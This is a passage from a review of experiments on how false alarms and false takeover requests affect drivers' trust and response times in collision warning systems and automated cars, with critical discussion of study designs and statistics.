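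More false alarms don't always mean less trust. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested an automated aid for recognising targets. Trust didn't differ significantly between a version with few false alarms and a version with many, but it was higher among participants who had been told which kind of error the aid tended to make (its response bias). Ayoub and colleagues had likewise told their drivers to expect false alarms, and found little loss of trust. A false alarm probably reduces trust less when people know beforehand that the designers chose to accept some.

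### Distracted drivers still benefit from poor warnings

Half of the drivers in each of Lees and Lee's groups also had to scroll through phrases on a touchscreen and pick out matches. Among these distracted drivers, those with any of the three warning systems, including the one whose false warnings seemed random, lifted their foot off the accelerator sooner than those with none.

Maltz and Shinar, in *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, found something similar with 43 people who drove a simulator while doing a second task. Distracted drivers responded to the less reliable system's alarms by leaving more space to the car ahead. Drivers came to depend too much on the more reliable systems.

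In the final event, when the parked car pulled out, the type of warning made no significant difference. Either everyone reacts to a car that appears right in front of them, or one event per driver was too little data to detect a difference.

### One false ambulance alert or two

The ambulance experiments used far fewer alerts, closer to the number a driver might get in a month. In the 2023 experiment by Weibull and colleagues, 110 people drove for half an hour on a simulated three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. Slower traffic filled the middle and right lanes, so most drivers stayed in the left one. After 11, 19 and 27 minutes, an ambulance or police car came up behind them at 165 km/h. A control group got no alerts. The others got an alert 15 seconds before the vehicle was due to pass, or a false alert when no emergency vehicle was coming.

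All drivers in this comparison received a true final alert. The measure was how long they took to leave the lane once the emergency vehicle was visible.

| First two alerts | Average time to move over at the third |
|---|---|
| Both true | 14.24 seconds |
| One true, one false | 17.57 seconds |
| Both false | 19.81 seconds |

Drivers who had received at least one false alert averaged 18.25 seconds, significantly slower than those who had received only true ones. The difference between one false alert and two wasn't significant (p = 0.067), and Weibull and colleagues conclude that a single false alert did about as much harm as two. That conclusion is a little strong, because the times in the table rise steadily with the number of false alerts, as they should if drivers keep a running estimate of how often the alerts are true. A larger experiment might well have found a significant difference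 between one and two.

Weibull and colleagues cite two earlier studies of collision warnings in which false alarms changed drivers' behaviour only when they outnumbered true ones. In their own study, one false alert out of two seemed to be enough to change drivers' behaviour.

Some of the four-second gap may be due to inexperience rather than distrust, because drivers moved over faster each time an emergency vehicle approached, even in the control group. By the third event, drivers with two true alerts had already made way for two emergency vehicles, drivers with one false alert had done so once, and drivers with two false alerts had never done so.

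The published averages imply that the control group, which got no alert, took about 20 seconds at the third event. Drivers who had received two false alerts took about as long, so the alert was no longer helping them much, but it hadn't slowed them down either.

The 2026 experiment by Weibull and colleagues avoids the practice problem by varying only the order of the true and false alerts. No driver in either group had met an emergency vehicle before the first true alert, yet those who had started with a false alert held up the ambulance almost seven seconds longer than the others.

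The effect didn't last. At their second true alert, the drivers who had started with a false one held up the ambulance for 3.95 seconds, less than half as long as at their first. The other group received its false alert between the two true ones, and its delay rose from 1.58 to 3.6 seconds, which wasn't a significant change. Weibull and colleagues infer that an early true alert protects drivers against the effect of a later false one. No group received only true alerts, though, so we can't tell whether both groups were still slower than they would have been without a false alert.

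The two experiments also gave conflicting results. The 2023 article makes the same comparison, between responses to the first real emergency vehicle with and without an earlier false alert. Drivers who had already had a false alert moved over after 17.87 seconds on average, compared with 21.82 seconds for drivers getting their first alert. The false alert seems to have made drivers faster, perhaps because they had learned what the alert was.

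Weibull and colleagues didn't test that difference, and the later experiment measured the ambulance's delay instead of the time to move over. But the contradiction is a good reason not to treat those seven seconds as the typical effect of one false alert.

### Alerts that made no difference

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested alerts on people whose only task was to watch the road. In the first experiment, 46 drivers aged 18 to 25 saw dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard that called for an immediate response, and the driver pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. Three short beeps sounded at some point between 0.5 seconds before the hazard began and 0.1 seconds after. The beeps were missing from a fifth of the clips in this part of the experiment.

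The beeps helped regardless of their timing. When the beeps came half a second early, drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard started together. Such short times are possible because drivers can often see a hazard building up. With the earliest beeps, drivers located the hazard about 400 milliseconds sooner than with no beeps, and their accuracy was only about 3 percentage points lower.

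The second experiment added false alarms. A new group of 48 drivers saw clips, only half of which contained a hazard, and beeps sounded in half of the clips. For some drivers 80% of the beeps were true, and for the others 50%. When there was a hazard, the beeps now made no significant difference to speed or accuracy in either group. The response times fitted the assumption of no effect about 12 times better than the assumption of an effect.

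The false alarms may not be the only cause of the difference, because other things changed between the experiments. In the first, a hazard was certain to appear, so drivers could effectively answer as soon as they heard a beep. In the second, they first had to decide whether there was a hazard, and the average response time in comparable clips rose from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds. Drivers were also right more than 90% of the time without help, so there was little room for the beeps to improve their accuracy.

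In clips without a hazard, the drivers answered sooner if there had been a beep, so they still heard the beeps. They probably didn't rely on them because their own view of the road was better evidence.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* suggests that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms per session and then stop using the alerts. Its participants heard at least 20 false alarms, while some simulator experiments that found little harm had eight or fewer. But the other results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. Weibull and colleagues found slower responses after one or two false alerts, and distracted drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment still benefited from warnings after up to 12 false ones.

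What the driver is doing seems to matter more than how often the warnings are true. Beeps did not help people who were already watching the road, even though 80% of the beeps were true, while warnings helped people who were looking at a touchscreen, even though only 29% of those warnings were true. A driver reading a novel is much more like the second group.

How harmful false warnings appear also depends on the comparison group. Drivers who have heard false warnings often respond more slowly or brake less than drivers given accurate ones, but they usually perform about the same as drivers given no warnings. This was true in the beep experiment, after two false ambulance alerts, and for how much Lees and Lee's drivers slowed down at dangerous events.

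In one apparent exception, Lees and Lee's undistracted drivers who received false warnings lifted their foot off the accelerator later than those with no system. False alarms can't have been the cause, because drivers with the accurate system were late too. The drivers may have been waiting for the warning.

The main risk from false alarms in a collision warning system is that the system becomes useless. This would be more serious for takeover requests, because a driver who ignores one isn't already driving.

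### Half an hour in a simulator

Most of these experiments can show that false alarms cause a change in behaviour, because the experimenters decided who received them. Cause is harder to establish from records of real driving, because drivers who get many false warnings may also drive on busier roads or follow other cars more closely, and either habit could affect how they respond.

Experiments with this much control present alarms unrealistically often. Lees and Lee's drivers heard 12 false or unnecessary warnings in about 16 miles. In a road test that Lees and Lee cite, a collision warning system gave 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles, so a driver would need to cover almost 2,700 miles to hear 12. At that rate, drivers might forget each false alarm before the next one came. They might also learn over several months that a particular bridge always sets off the warning, and stop minding it.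 Researchers can't observe either effect in a half-hour session. Longer sessions could bore drivers, as several in the 2026 ambulance experiment complained of boredom after 20 minutes.

The participants also had little to lose. Lees and Lee paid their distracted drivers ten cents for each correct phrase on the touchscreen and nothing extra for avoiding a crash. Breznitz's volunteers, who were waiting for a shock, had more reason to care whether the warning was true than most people in the later experiments. Real danger might make drivers more willing to respond to a doubtful warning, in line with the cost rule, but it might also make a false warning more upsetting.

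Few of the participants were experts. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots, and the digit-search participants were undergraduates. The 2023 ambulance experiment compared 54 new drivers with 56 who had held a licence for at least ten years and drove at least 15,000 km a year, and the two groups moved over equally fast. But neither group had been told about the alerts beforehand, so the experienced drivers had no experience with the alerts themselves. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, may work with the same alert system for years.

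None of the drivers in these experiments had to take back control from an automated car. They already had their hands on the wheel and their feet near the pedals, and even those using the touchscreen looked up every few seconds, so checking a warning took almost no effort. A driver who has been reading for 20 minutes in an automated car has to put the book down, find the hazard and work out what the surrounding cars are doing before the car stops driving itself.

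## Driving experiments with false takeover requests

In experiments with automated cars, false takeover requests have done little damage to drivers' trust and haven't measurably slowed the next takeover. Misses, where the car failed to request a takeover that was needed, did more harm to both trust and speed. However, most of the experiments measured trust, a few measured speed, and hardly any counted the drivers who didn't take over at all, so it is still uncertain whether a driver who has answered several false requests will answer a true one properly.

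### Misses cost more trust than false requests do

In the simulator experiment by Ayoub and colleagues at the University of Michigan, each driver met eight events, half in the countryside and half in town. For one group, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false. For another, the car made no request at those four points, although the hazards were real. The first, fourth, seventh and eighth requests were true for everyone. Only the missed requests lowered average trust by much.

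The researchers wanted to predict trust from physiological signals, so they included the errors to produce different levels of trust among drivers. False requests worked poorly for producing these differences.

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same design and sorts the drivers into believers (high trust), oscillators (trust that went up and down) and disbelievers (low trust). The profiles didn't match the three experimental groups, so four false requests did not reliably turn a driver into a disbeliever. Differences between people probably mattered as much as the errors they experienced.

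This paper almost certainly describes the same experiment as Ayoub and colleagues' paper. The researchers recruited 74 people and used 70 of them for the profiles. Ayoub and colleagues analysed 59 people and excluded 15, which also makes 74, and the ages match. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

Another Michigan experiment, by Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), did use different people. In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, 80 people did a visual search task while a simulated car drove itself and warned them about stopped vehicles. Each trial had 12 events. Depending on the group, the system made no errors, gave four false alarms, missed four obstacles, or made two errors of each kind. Trust at the end was significantly higher after false alarms than after misses.

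The scoring may have contributed to this difference. Participants earned points in the search task and lost some whenever they failed to take control in time and the emergency brakes came on. A miss could therefore reduce their score directly, while a false alarm took at most a few seconds from their searching. The analysis also treats two drives by each of the 80 people as 160 independent results, which makes the finding look more certain than it is, though the difference is large enough that it would probably still appear in a stricter test. The paper doesn't separately compare false alarms with error-free driving, so it can't show how much the false alarms reduced trust.

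Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, varied the number of errors as well as the kind. Sixty people with no experience of automated cars drove a simulator, some of them while doing another task. Each drive had 15 events, and the car recognised 93%, 80% or 60% of them correctly, making one, three or six errors. Trust was higher when the errors were false alarms than when they were misses. Confidence in the car fell sharply as misses became more frequent.

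An experiment without any false requests supports the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 drivers whose simulated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In half of the runs, drivers saw an on-screen message to brake. Their trust in the car during a run depended more on whether they got this warning than on how heavy the traffic was. The car drove equally badly with and without the message, so drivers seem to have objected to its failing without warning.

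In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li and Butz (2025) tested 30 people with systems that were 100%, 75% or 50% reliable, and described the reliability to them in positive or negative terms. The "false-alarm" and "miss" events were types of road situation in which the system could be right or wrong, so the experiment does not compare false requests with misses. Participants responded to the system's suggestion by pressing a key, which is very different from putting down a book and taking the wheel. The experiment is therefore better evidence about trust in a car's advice than about takeovers.

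### What the trust ratings measure

The trust ratings are almost the opposite of what the simple learning model predicts. In that model, trust is the driver's estimate of how many requests are true, so false requests should lower trust and misses shouldn't affect it, because a miss isn't a request.

The most likely explanation is that people rate their trust in an automated car by whether they think it will keep them safe. If the car fails to request a takeover when one is needed, that is direct evidence that it might not. A false request could even be a mildly good sign, since it suggests that the car errs on the side of caution. If so, a driver could rate their trust at eight out of ten and still think that half of the car's requests are unnecessary.

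Drivers' behaviour can change even when their trust ratings stay stable. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) found that drivers who received partly inaccurate information took longer to respond to takeover requests than drivers who received accurate information, but their trust ratings weren't significantly lower.

### The next takeover is hardly any slower

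Chen and Liu measured how errors affected the speed of the next takeover. Drivers took 0.41 seconds longer to take over after a miss, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 11 metres in that time. After a false alarm they were 0.14 seconds faster, but this difference wasn't significant.

The published versions of these results conflict. According to the abstract on the publisher's web page for *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, false alarms lengthened reaction time by 0.14 seconds and misses shortened takeover time, but the sentence just before that says misses prolonged takeovers. The web page probably gives the wrong signs for these effects. In either version, a false alarm changes reaction time by about 0.14 seconds, which is negligible if the driver has ten seconds to respond.

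It is also much smaller than the delays in some of the experiments on warnings. In the first ambulance experiment by Weibull and colleagues, drivers who had received a false alert took about four seconds longer to move over than those who had received only true ones. One reason for the difference may be that drivers could ignore an ambulance alert without danger to themselves, while a takeover request leaves them little choice. Another may be that a false takeover request gives the driver practice at stopping the other task, finding the wheel and taking control. Taylor and colleagues note that repeated takeovers tend to make drivers faster. A miss gives no such practice, so some of the 0.41 seconds may reflect less practice instead of lower trust.

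The Michigan design could separate the effects of practice and distrust. Before the seventh request, drivers in the false-request group had received four false requests and two true ones, while the control group had received six true ones. Both groups had therefore practised on the same number of requests, and the seventh and eighth requests were true for both. If the false-request group took over more slowly on those two, distrust would be the natural explanation. However, the two Michigan papers are about trust ratings, not this comparison.

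### Few drivers refuse

Taylor and colleagues measured how often drivers in a simulator complied with takeover requests. A small humanoid robot announced events on the road and asked the driver to take over. The experimenters told the 30 participants that they didn't have to comply, and if someone declined, the car avoided the obstacle by itself. Each participant received eight requests, four in each of two drives.

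The robot gave half of the participants only accurate information, while about a third of what it told the other half was wrong. In the first drive, it immediately explained what was happening and why. In the second, it gave a shorter message, and the driver could ask for more.

Drivers refused 9 of the 240 requests. The published test statistics fit the following division, in which each cell stands for 60 requests:

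| Refusals | Accurate robot | Partly inaccurate robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation at once | 2 | 3 |
| Short message, more on request | 0 | 4 |

With the short messages, drivers refused the inaccurate robot significantly more often (p = 0.035), but that result seems to depend on only four refusals. If 4 of 15 drivers refused in one group and 0 of 15 in the other, Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.10. The difference may be real, but establishing it would take a larger experiment.

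The effect on response time was clearer. Drivers with the inaccurate robot took control an average of 2.45 seconds after its message ended, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. Taylor and colleagues think these drivers looked for confirmation on the road before they acted. People in the alarm experiments did much the same when they had reason to doubt an alarm. At 100 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds.

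These requests weren't false, because the fog, the tunnel and the roadworks were real. Only the robot's account of them was unreliable. The experiment shows what happens when drivers doubt the source of a request, which is one way a cry-wolf effect could arise, but it doesn't show that false requests create that doubt.

Unreliable automation can also make people more willing to take over, as it did in an online study that Taylor and colleagues cite. A driver who thinks the car is incompetent has a good reason to want to take control. After several errors, drivers may therefore be more inclined to act on a request even though they are less inclined to believe it.

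The nine refusals came from participants who had been told they didn't have to comply. Even then, 96% of requests got a response, so outright refusal should be rarer still when it means stopping on a motorway.

### A false request on a test track

Two experiments in a real car come closer to the situation of the driver with the novel. DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, and Dresden University of Technology (TU Dresden) ran both at the Lausitzring, a test track in eastern Germany.

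In the first, which DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022) describes, 36 people travelled around the circuit at up to 50 km/h. Some watched the road, and others did a visually demanding task on a tablet. A safety driver sat with them and could brake if necessary. Every participant met four situations, which an experimenter in the back seat triggered with a button after several uneventful laps. One was a false request. The other three were silent failures, in which the car:

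- drove over the line at a stop sign
- drifted slowly into the opposite lane
- swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there

Everyone took over after the false request, including those with the tablet. In the silent failures, between 58% and 89% of the people with the tablet failed to take the right action in time, depending on the situation, as did between 24% and 61% of those who were only watching. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) therefore describes the response to the false request as "of little concern".

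That is a fair description of the takeover itself, since drivers at moderate speed on a closed track can take the wheel unnecessarily without much trouble. But the result has almost no bearing on the cry-wolf effect, because each driver received only one false request and had no earlier one to make them doubt it. Drivers can't tell a first false request from a true one until they have looked at the road. To find a cry-wolf effect, the experimenters would have had to follow the false request with a true one.

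Even for first requests, a response from all 36 drivers does not show that every driver would respond. If 8% of all drivers failed to respond, a sample of 36 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

In the second experiment, some people apparently did fail to respond. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes 49 people who rode in what they believed was an automated car. A safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick from behind a partition. The participants read books, answered emails or did whatever else they liked. After several quiet laps, each received one takeover request, either with no apparent cause or with "sensor malfunction" displayed as the reason.

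On average, the participants had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds. Four people, about 8% of the participants, made no attempt to take control. The context suggests that they didn't respond to the takeover request, which was the first of their lives, so they can't have learned to ignore it. They may not have noticed or understood it, or they may have expected the car to handle the situation. If a similar share of drivers on the road don't respond to a first request, researchers need to know that share before they can blame later failures on false requests.

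The experiment also compared a false request with one that the driver could understand. A broken sensor justifies a takeover request even if the road ahead turns out to be clear. In Lees and Lee's experiment on collision warnings, drivers responded much better to a system whose needless warnings they could explain. In the takeover experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of request, and heart rate variability differed only marginally. Trust fell somewhat in the experiment as a whole.

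The explanation may have made so little difference for several reasons. One request may not be enough for drivers to form an opinion. "Sensor malfunction" is also not a very reassuring explanation, because it means part of the car is broken. Lees and Lee's drivers, by contrast, could see that another vehicle had caused the warning. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

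### Early errors, late errors and recovery

In the second ambulance experiment, a false alert did more harm when it came first. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an experiment that could test whether the same is true in a simulated automated car. Nineteen students drove through scenarios that each contained four incidents. The car gave an alarm for all four, gave no alarms, or gave an extra false alarm either before the first incident or between the third and fourth.

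The learning model predicts a small difference at most. A driver with no particular expectation would start with an estimate of 50%, and a false alarm at the start would lower it by 17 percentage points, to 33%. After three true alarms, the estimate would be 80%, and a false alarm would lower it by 13 points, to 67%. By the end of the scenario, both drivers would have received four true alarms and one false one, so both estimates would be 71%.

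Even a clear difference between the two orders would be hard to interpret in this experiment. Every student experienced all four alarm patterns, so a false alarm at the start of one scenario could come after many true alarms in earlier ones. The trust scale also mixed an attitude with a behaviour. While the car was driving, students used two buttons on the wheel to rate their trust from one to five. As soon as they drove manually, the system recorded their trust as zero. A student who took over because of the weather, or to have something to do, would therefore be recorded as having no trust in the car.

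*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) compared early and late errors more cleanly, although the errors were dangerous swerves rather than false requests. Forty people watched YouTube videos while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. During the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The swerves came near the beginning for half of the drivers and near the end for the other half.

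The drivers rated their trust eight times per drive on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment doesn't support the idea that first impressions are decisive, but drivers varied so much that it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

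Ebinger and colleagues also explain why earlier research on the timing of errors gave conflicting results. If researchers give participants a questionnaire at the end, a late error seems to do more damage because participants remember it better. If they add up ratings made throughout the session, an early error seems worse because the total includes the whole slow recovery, while after a late error the session ends before most of the recovery. Experiments on the order of false requests could produce the same contradiction.

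Among drivers with early failures, trust had risen significantly ten seconds after the second swerve ended. It kept rising over the next few ratings and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. If trust can recover after a car swerves into the next lane, it can presumably recover after a false request too.

Trust in takeover requests may recover more slowly than trust in the car's driving. Every minute of smooth driving is evidence that the car can steer, but drivers can learn whether its requests are reliable only from more requests. A driver who gets two false requests in a row and then none for a month has a month of reasons to trust the car's driving and nothing to correct their opinion of its requests. Ebinger and colleagues' experiment can't show how long that opinion lasts.

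### Frequent requests and forewarned drivers

Like the laboratory experiments on alarms, the takeover experiments presented requests far more often than drivers would receive them on the road. Taylor and colleagues' participants received eight requests in two drives of about seven minutes each. Chen and Liu's drivers encountered 15 events per drive. In the experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, the critical moment came two to four minutes into each run.

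A driver who expects a takeover request every two minutes is unlikely to become absorbed in a novel. They probably pay some attention to the road and can respond quickly whether or not they trust the request. Frequent requests could therefore hide a cry-wolf effect. They could also exaggerate one, because four false requests in half an hour are more annoying than four in a year. It is hard to know which influence is stronger.

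Participants also knew more about what to expect than ordinary drivers would. Ayoub and colleagues told the drivers in the false-request group to expect false alarms. Correa-Jullian and colleagues had participants practise responding to a takeover request before the experiment began. Taylor and colleagues announced that some events would require a takeover. A buyer who doesn't know that the car can make false requests may react more strongly to the first one. The participants in the first test-track experiment didn't know its real purpose, which makes their calm response to a false request more convincing, but they each received only one.

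What counts as a false request may also differ between the experiment and the road, because an experimenter decides in advance which requests are false, while a driver can only judge by what they see. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, points out that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then don't respond. Requesting a takeover well before a hazard gives drivers more time, but it also gives them longer to look at an empty road and conclude that nothing is wrong. They may therefore count more requests as false than the car's makers do.

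Simulators also remove most of the danger, so Ebinger and colleagues tried to make one drive feel risky by combining heavy rain, small swerves and the threat of losing half of the payment. Drivers' average trust was 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in an easy drive, and they took control on their own initiative 3.3 times instead of 1.3. The swerves alone could explain some of the difference, as could the order of the drives, since the risky one always came second. Still, drivers who feel at risk seem more willing to take control, so drivers on a real motorway may be more willing to respond to a doubtful request than people in a simulator are.

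None of these experiments followed the same drivers for weeks. Drivers would need time and repetition to form a habit of ignoring requests, or of finishing what they are reading before responding. A half-hour session with four false requests shows how people react while they are still learning what the system does, but a single false request on a test track is too little to show even that.

### Does a false request keep drivers alert?

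A more favourable interpretation of these results is that a false request may remind drivers that they may have to take over, so they pay more attention afterwards. The abstract alarm experiments by Dixon and colleagues gave some reason to expect this, because false alarms made participants rely less on the system while it was silent.

The second test-track experiment supports the first half of this idea. After the false request, participants spent about 44% of a ten-minute period looking at the road and the parts of the car they needed for driving, up from 35% before, an increase of nearly a minute. The increase probably wasn't just an effect of time, since people usually come to rely more on automation as they use it.

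But the request didn't have to be false to have this effect, since attention rose by about as much in the group that saw the "sensor malfunction" message. The interruption alone seems to have been enough. If so, false requests have no special benefit, because a true one should make drivers just as alert.

The experiment also tested whether the extra attention helped. A few minutes after the request, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without a warning. Nobody took control both safely and in time. Six people took over a little late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and narrowly kept it from leaving its own lane completely. Forty reacted too late or not at all.

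In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, most of the people who were only watching the road stopped a similar drift, and somewhat more than 30% failed. The two experiments differed in other ways and may have defined success differently. But the gap is large, and it suggests that looking up more often is a poor substitute for watching the road. A driver who looks at the road 44% of the time can easily miss a slow drift between glances.

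This test is incomplete because every participant had received a request before the drift, so there was no group to show how people would have done without one. The false request may have helped a little, or not at all. A silent failure is also the hardest case, since nothing alerts the driver. Extra alertness might be more useful when the car does issue a request, because the driver would already know something about the traffic. The closest evidence for that is Chen and Liu's 0.14-second difference, which is too small to matter and could be due to chance.

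It is also unclear how long the extra attention lasts. The test-track figure is an average over ten minutes. In Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, drivers watched the road more when the car swerved, then quickly went back to their videos. By the end of the drive, they were watching the road about as much as at the beginning. A false request is less alarming than a swerve, so its effect may well fade sooner.

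DEKRA also describes the extra attention as a loss of comfort, because people spent less time on their books and emails, which are much of the reason for having a Level 3 car. A designer who wants drivers to look at the road more often can use a monitoring request instead, which tells the driver to watch and be ready while the automation stays in control.

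## Experiments on staged requests and explanations

A monitoring request tells the driver to pay attention before the car's system has determined whether a takeover is necessary. In a staged design, a takeover request follows only if the danger turns out to be real. Otherwise the car cancels the monitoring request, and the driver can go back to reading. A false alarm then interrupts the driver for a few seconds instead of causing an unnecessary takeover. But the car sends monitoring requests on weak evidence, so most will not be followed by a takeover request, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

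### Watching before taking over

*Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a staged design in a driving simulator, where the car sent monitoring requests based on location. A car can use a map to locate zebra crossings long before its camera can detect whether anyone is about to step onto one. Cars approved under Regulation 157 stay on roads without pedestrians, but the same method could work for roadworks.

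Participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself through towns at 50 km/h. Twelve seconds before each of five crossings, a gong sounded, a voice said "Please monitor" and a yellow eye symbol appeared on the dashboard. A parked truck or a bus stop hid anyone waiting to cross. Nothing happened at three of the crossings, but at the other two, pedestrians stepped out seven seconds after the monitoring request. The car then issued a takeover request and switched its automation off, five seconds before it would have hit them. In a separate drive, the same people received takeover requests without monitoring requests.

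With monitoring requests, the 38 drivers in the analysis started braking 0.44 seconds sooner after the takeover request (1.86 seconds instead of 2.30). Lu and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.44 seconds of hard braking takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed. Drivers already had their eyes on the road at 61 of 68 takeover requests, compared with 15 of 67 without monitoring requests. They also braked unnecessarily at only 1 of 114 empty crossings.

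The staged system interrupted the game five times per drive instead of twice, but 31 of the 38 drivers preferred it. They also rated their workload lower and their confidence in the system higher.

The staged system gave drivers 12 seconds' notice in total, and the other system gave them five. A car could also give 12 seconds' notice by issuing a full takeover request at every crossing, but this would cause three needless takeovers. Lu and colleagues didn't test that option, so their experiment shows the value of an early signal but not whether drivers would keep complying with a mild signal for longer than with a demanding one.

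The cost rule gives a reason for doubt. Suppose that watching the road does a tenth as much harm as taking over. Ignoring a monitoring request also does less harm than ignoring a takeover request, because a takeover request will still follow if the danger is real. If that harm is a tenth as great too, the cut-off stays at 2%, because both harms have fallen by the same factor.

### Waiting for the second signal

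Drivers who trust the takeover request may wait for it even when they can see the danger. Lu and colleagues tested this at the last crossing of a final drive, where the car sent a monitoring request and pedestrians stepped out, but no takeover request came.

Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been relying on a takeover request. The other 35 braked, but about half a second later than they had after the second takeover request in the staged drive. Every earlier pedestrian had come with a takeover request, so the drivers had good reason to treat the absence of one as a sign of safety.

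Still, 35 of 38 is much better than the result of DEKRA's second test-track experiment, where nobody corrected a silent drift safely and in time. Pedestrians are easier to notice than a slow drift, which probably explains some of the difference. The monitoring request may also have helped, since it had made the drivers look up.

People also wait longer to respond when they know a more urgent signal will follow. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues describe an American test-track experiment with a four-step alert that began with "Prepare for manual control" and ended with a red demand to switch the automation off. Drivers took an average of 17 seconds to respond, partly because the first step came with a countdown. They responded to a single urgent request in 2.1 seconds with a threat outside the car and 2.3 seconds without one.

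### Eyes, hands and feet

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, went back to the video recordings of the staged drive to look for a cry-wolf effect. They recorded whether drivers got ready, how soon and how fully. They adapted these measures from Breznitz, who had recorded whether, how soon and how often volunteers pressed a pedal to weaken an expected shock, at a small cost in money.

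The researchers scored the position of the drivers' hands from 0 (both still on the tablet) to 3 (at least one on the wheel), and of their feet from 0 (far from the pedals) to 2 (over the brake). The order of the crossings was random, so some drivers began with two empty requests, some with two takeovers and the rest with one of each.

Every driver looked up at every monitoring request, after 0.7 seconds on average. By that measure, there was no cry-wolf effect at all. Hands and feet followed later and less often, and here the drivers' experience seemed to matter. Preparation tended to fall after an empty request and rise after a real takeover. At the third request, the results were:

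| Experience so far | Hands ready | Feet ready |
|---|---|---|
| Two empty requests | 3 of 6 drivers | 0 of 4 drivers |
| Two takeovers | 3 of 3 drivers | 4 of 4 drivers |

The result for hands could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.46). The result for feet is stronger (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the most extreme of several comparisons and comes from eight people. Even if half of all drivers moved a foot after two empty requests, a group of four would include no such driver one time in 16.

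The comparison also can't separate the harm done by empty requests from the effect of real takeovers. Drivers who had braked for pedestrians twice knew what was coming and which pedal they would need. Drivers counted as ready if they already had a foot near the pedals when the request came, and some may have left it there after the last takeover. The table justifies a larger experiment, but its evidence is too weak to estimate the size of a cry-wolf effect.

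If preparation does decline, that probably matters. At the second takeover, drivers with a foot over the brake pressed it after 1.2 seconds, while drivers with their feet far away took 2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in those extra 0.8 seconds. But drivers chose how much to prepare, so the prepared ones may already have been quicker to react.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed subtler changes after one or two empty requests. A few drivers kept playing for a moment before they looked up. Others checked the road briefly and returned to the game before the request had ended. Neither change would show up in a count of drivers who looked up.

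The 14-minute drive was probably too short to show how strong such habits can become, and nobody in the analysis had received more than two empty requests in a row. Participants probably expected at least one takeover, so each empty request may have made the next one seem more likely to be real. On the road, far fewer than two in five monitoring requests would lead to a takeover.

### When warnings of low confidence lead to nothing

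*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 34 people in a moving simulator. They received a notice whenever the automation had reduced confidence but was still working. The notice told them to be especially vigilant because they might have to take over. The 32-minute motorway drive included 16 stretches where the car might lose track of its lane.

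The notices matched the need to take over perfectly for some drivers, but for others the car usually handled the situation itself after a notice. The experiment also varied whether drivers could see why the car was drifting and whether it drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder.

When few notices had led to a failure and the cause was invisible, drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began, and some also responded later. Fewer drivers responded late when the notices were always right, so the late responses look like a cry-wolf effect. Fewer early takeovers aren't necessarily bad, since the notice only asked for vigilance.

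The direction of the drift didn't change this pattern, although the cost rule predicts that drivers will respond more readily when they might hit another car. Each of the eight combinations of conditions had only about four drivers, so the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

Drivers rated the notices useful and acceptable in all conditions, including those in which some drivers had begun to respond late, so a carmaker relying on customer ratings alone would have missed the delays.

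One possible remedy is to send fewer or milder requests when little is at stake. In *Time to Focus on the Road*, Lim, Kim and Lee (2025) used a simulator study to design monitoring requests that adapt to how urgent and critical the traffic situation is.

### Showing how sure the system is

A likelihood alarm gives different signals depending on how probable the danger is. The detector from the earlier example, with its low and high thresholds, shows what this could achieve. Suppose that the car gives a red alert above the high threshold and an amber one between the two. Per 20,000 cases, the driver would receive:

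| Alert | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 73 | 73 | 50% |
| Amber | 22 | 922 | 2% |

If the car gave only one kind of alert, at the low threshold, 9% of alerts would be true, and the driver couldn't tell the strong cases from the weak ones. Two levels make the red alerts much more credible, but 98% of the amber alerts are false. A driver who learned to ignore them would miss 22 more real cases, and the car would be no safer than one with only the high threshold. The false amber alerts might also reduce compliance with the red ones, if drivers judge the system as a whole.

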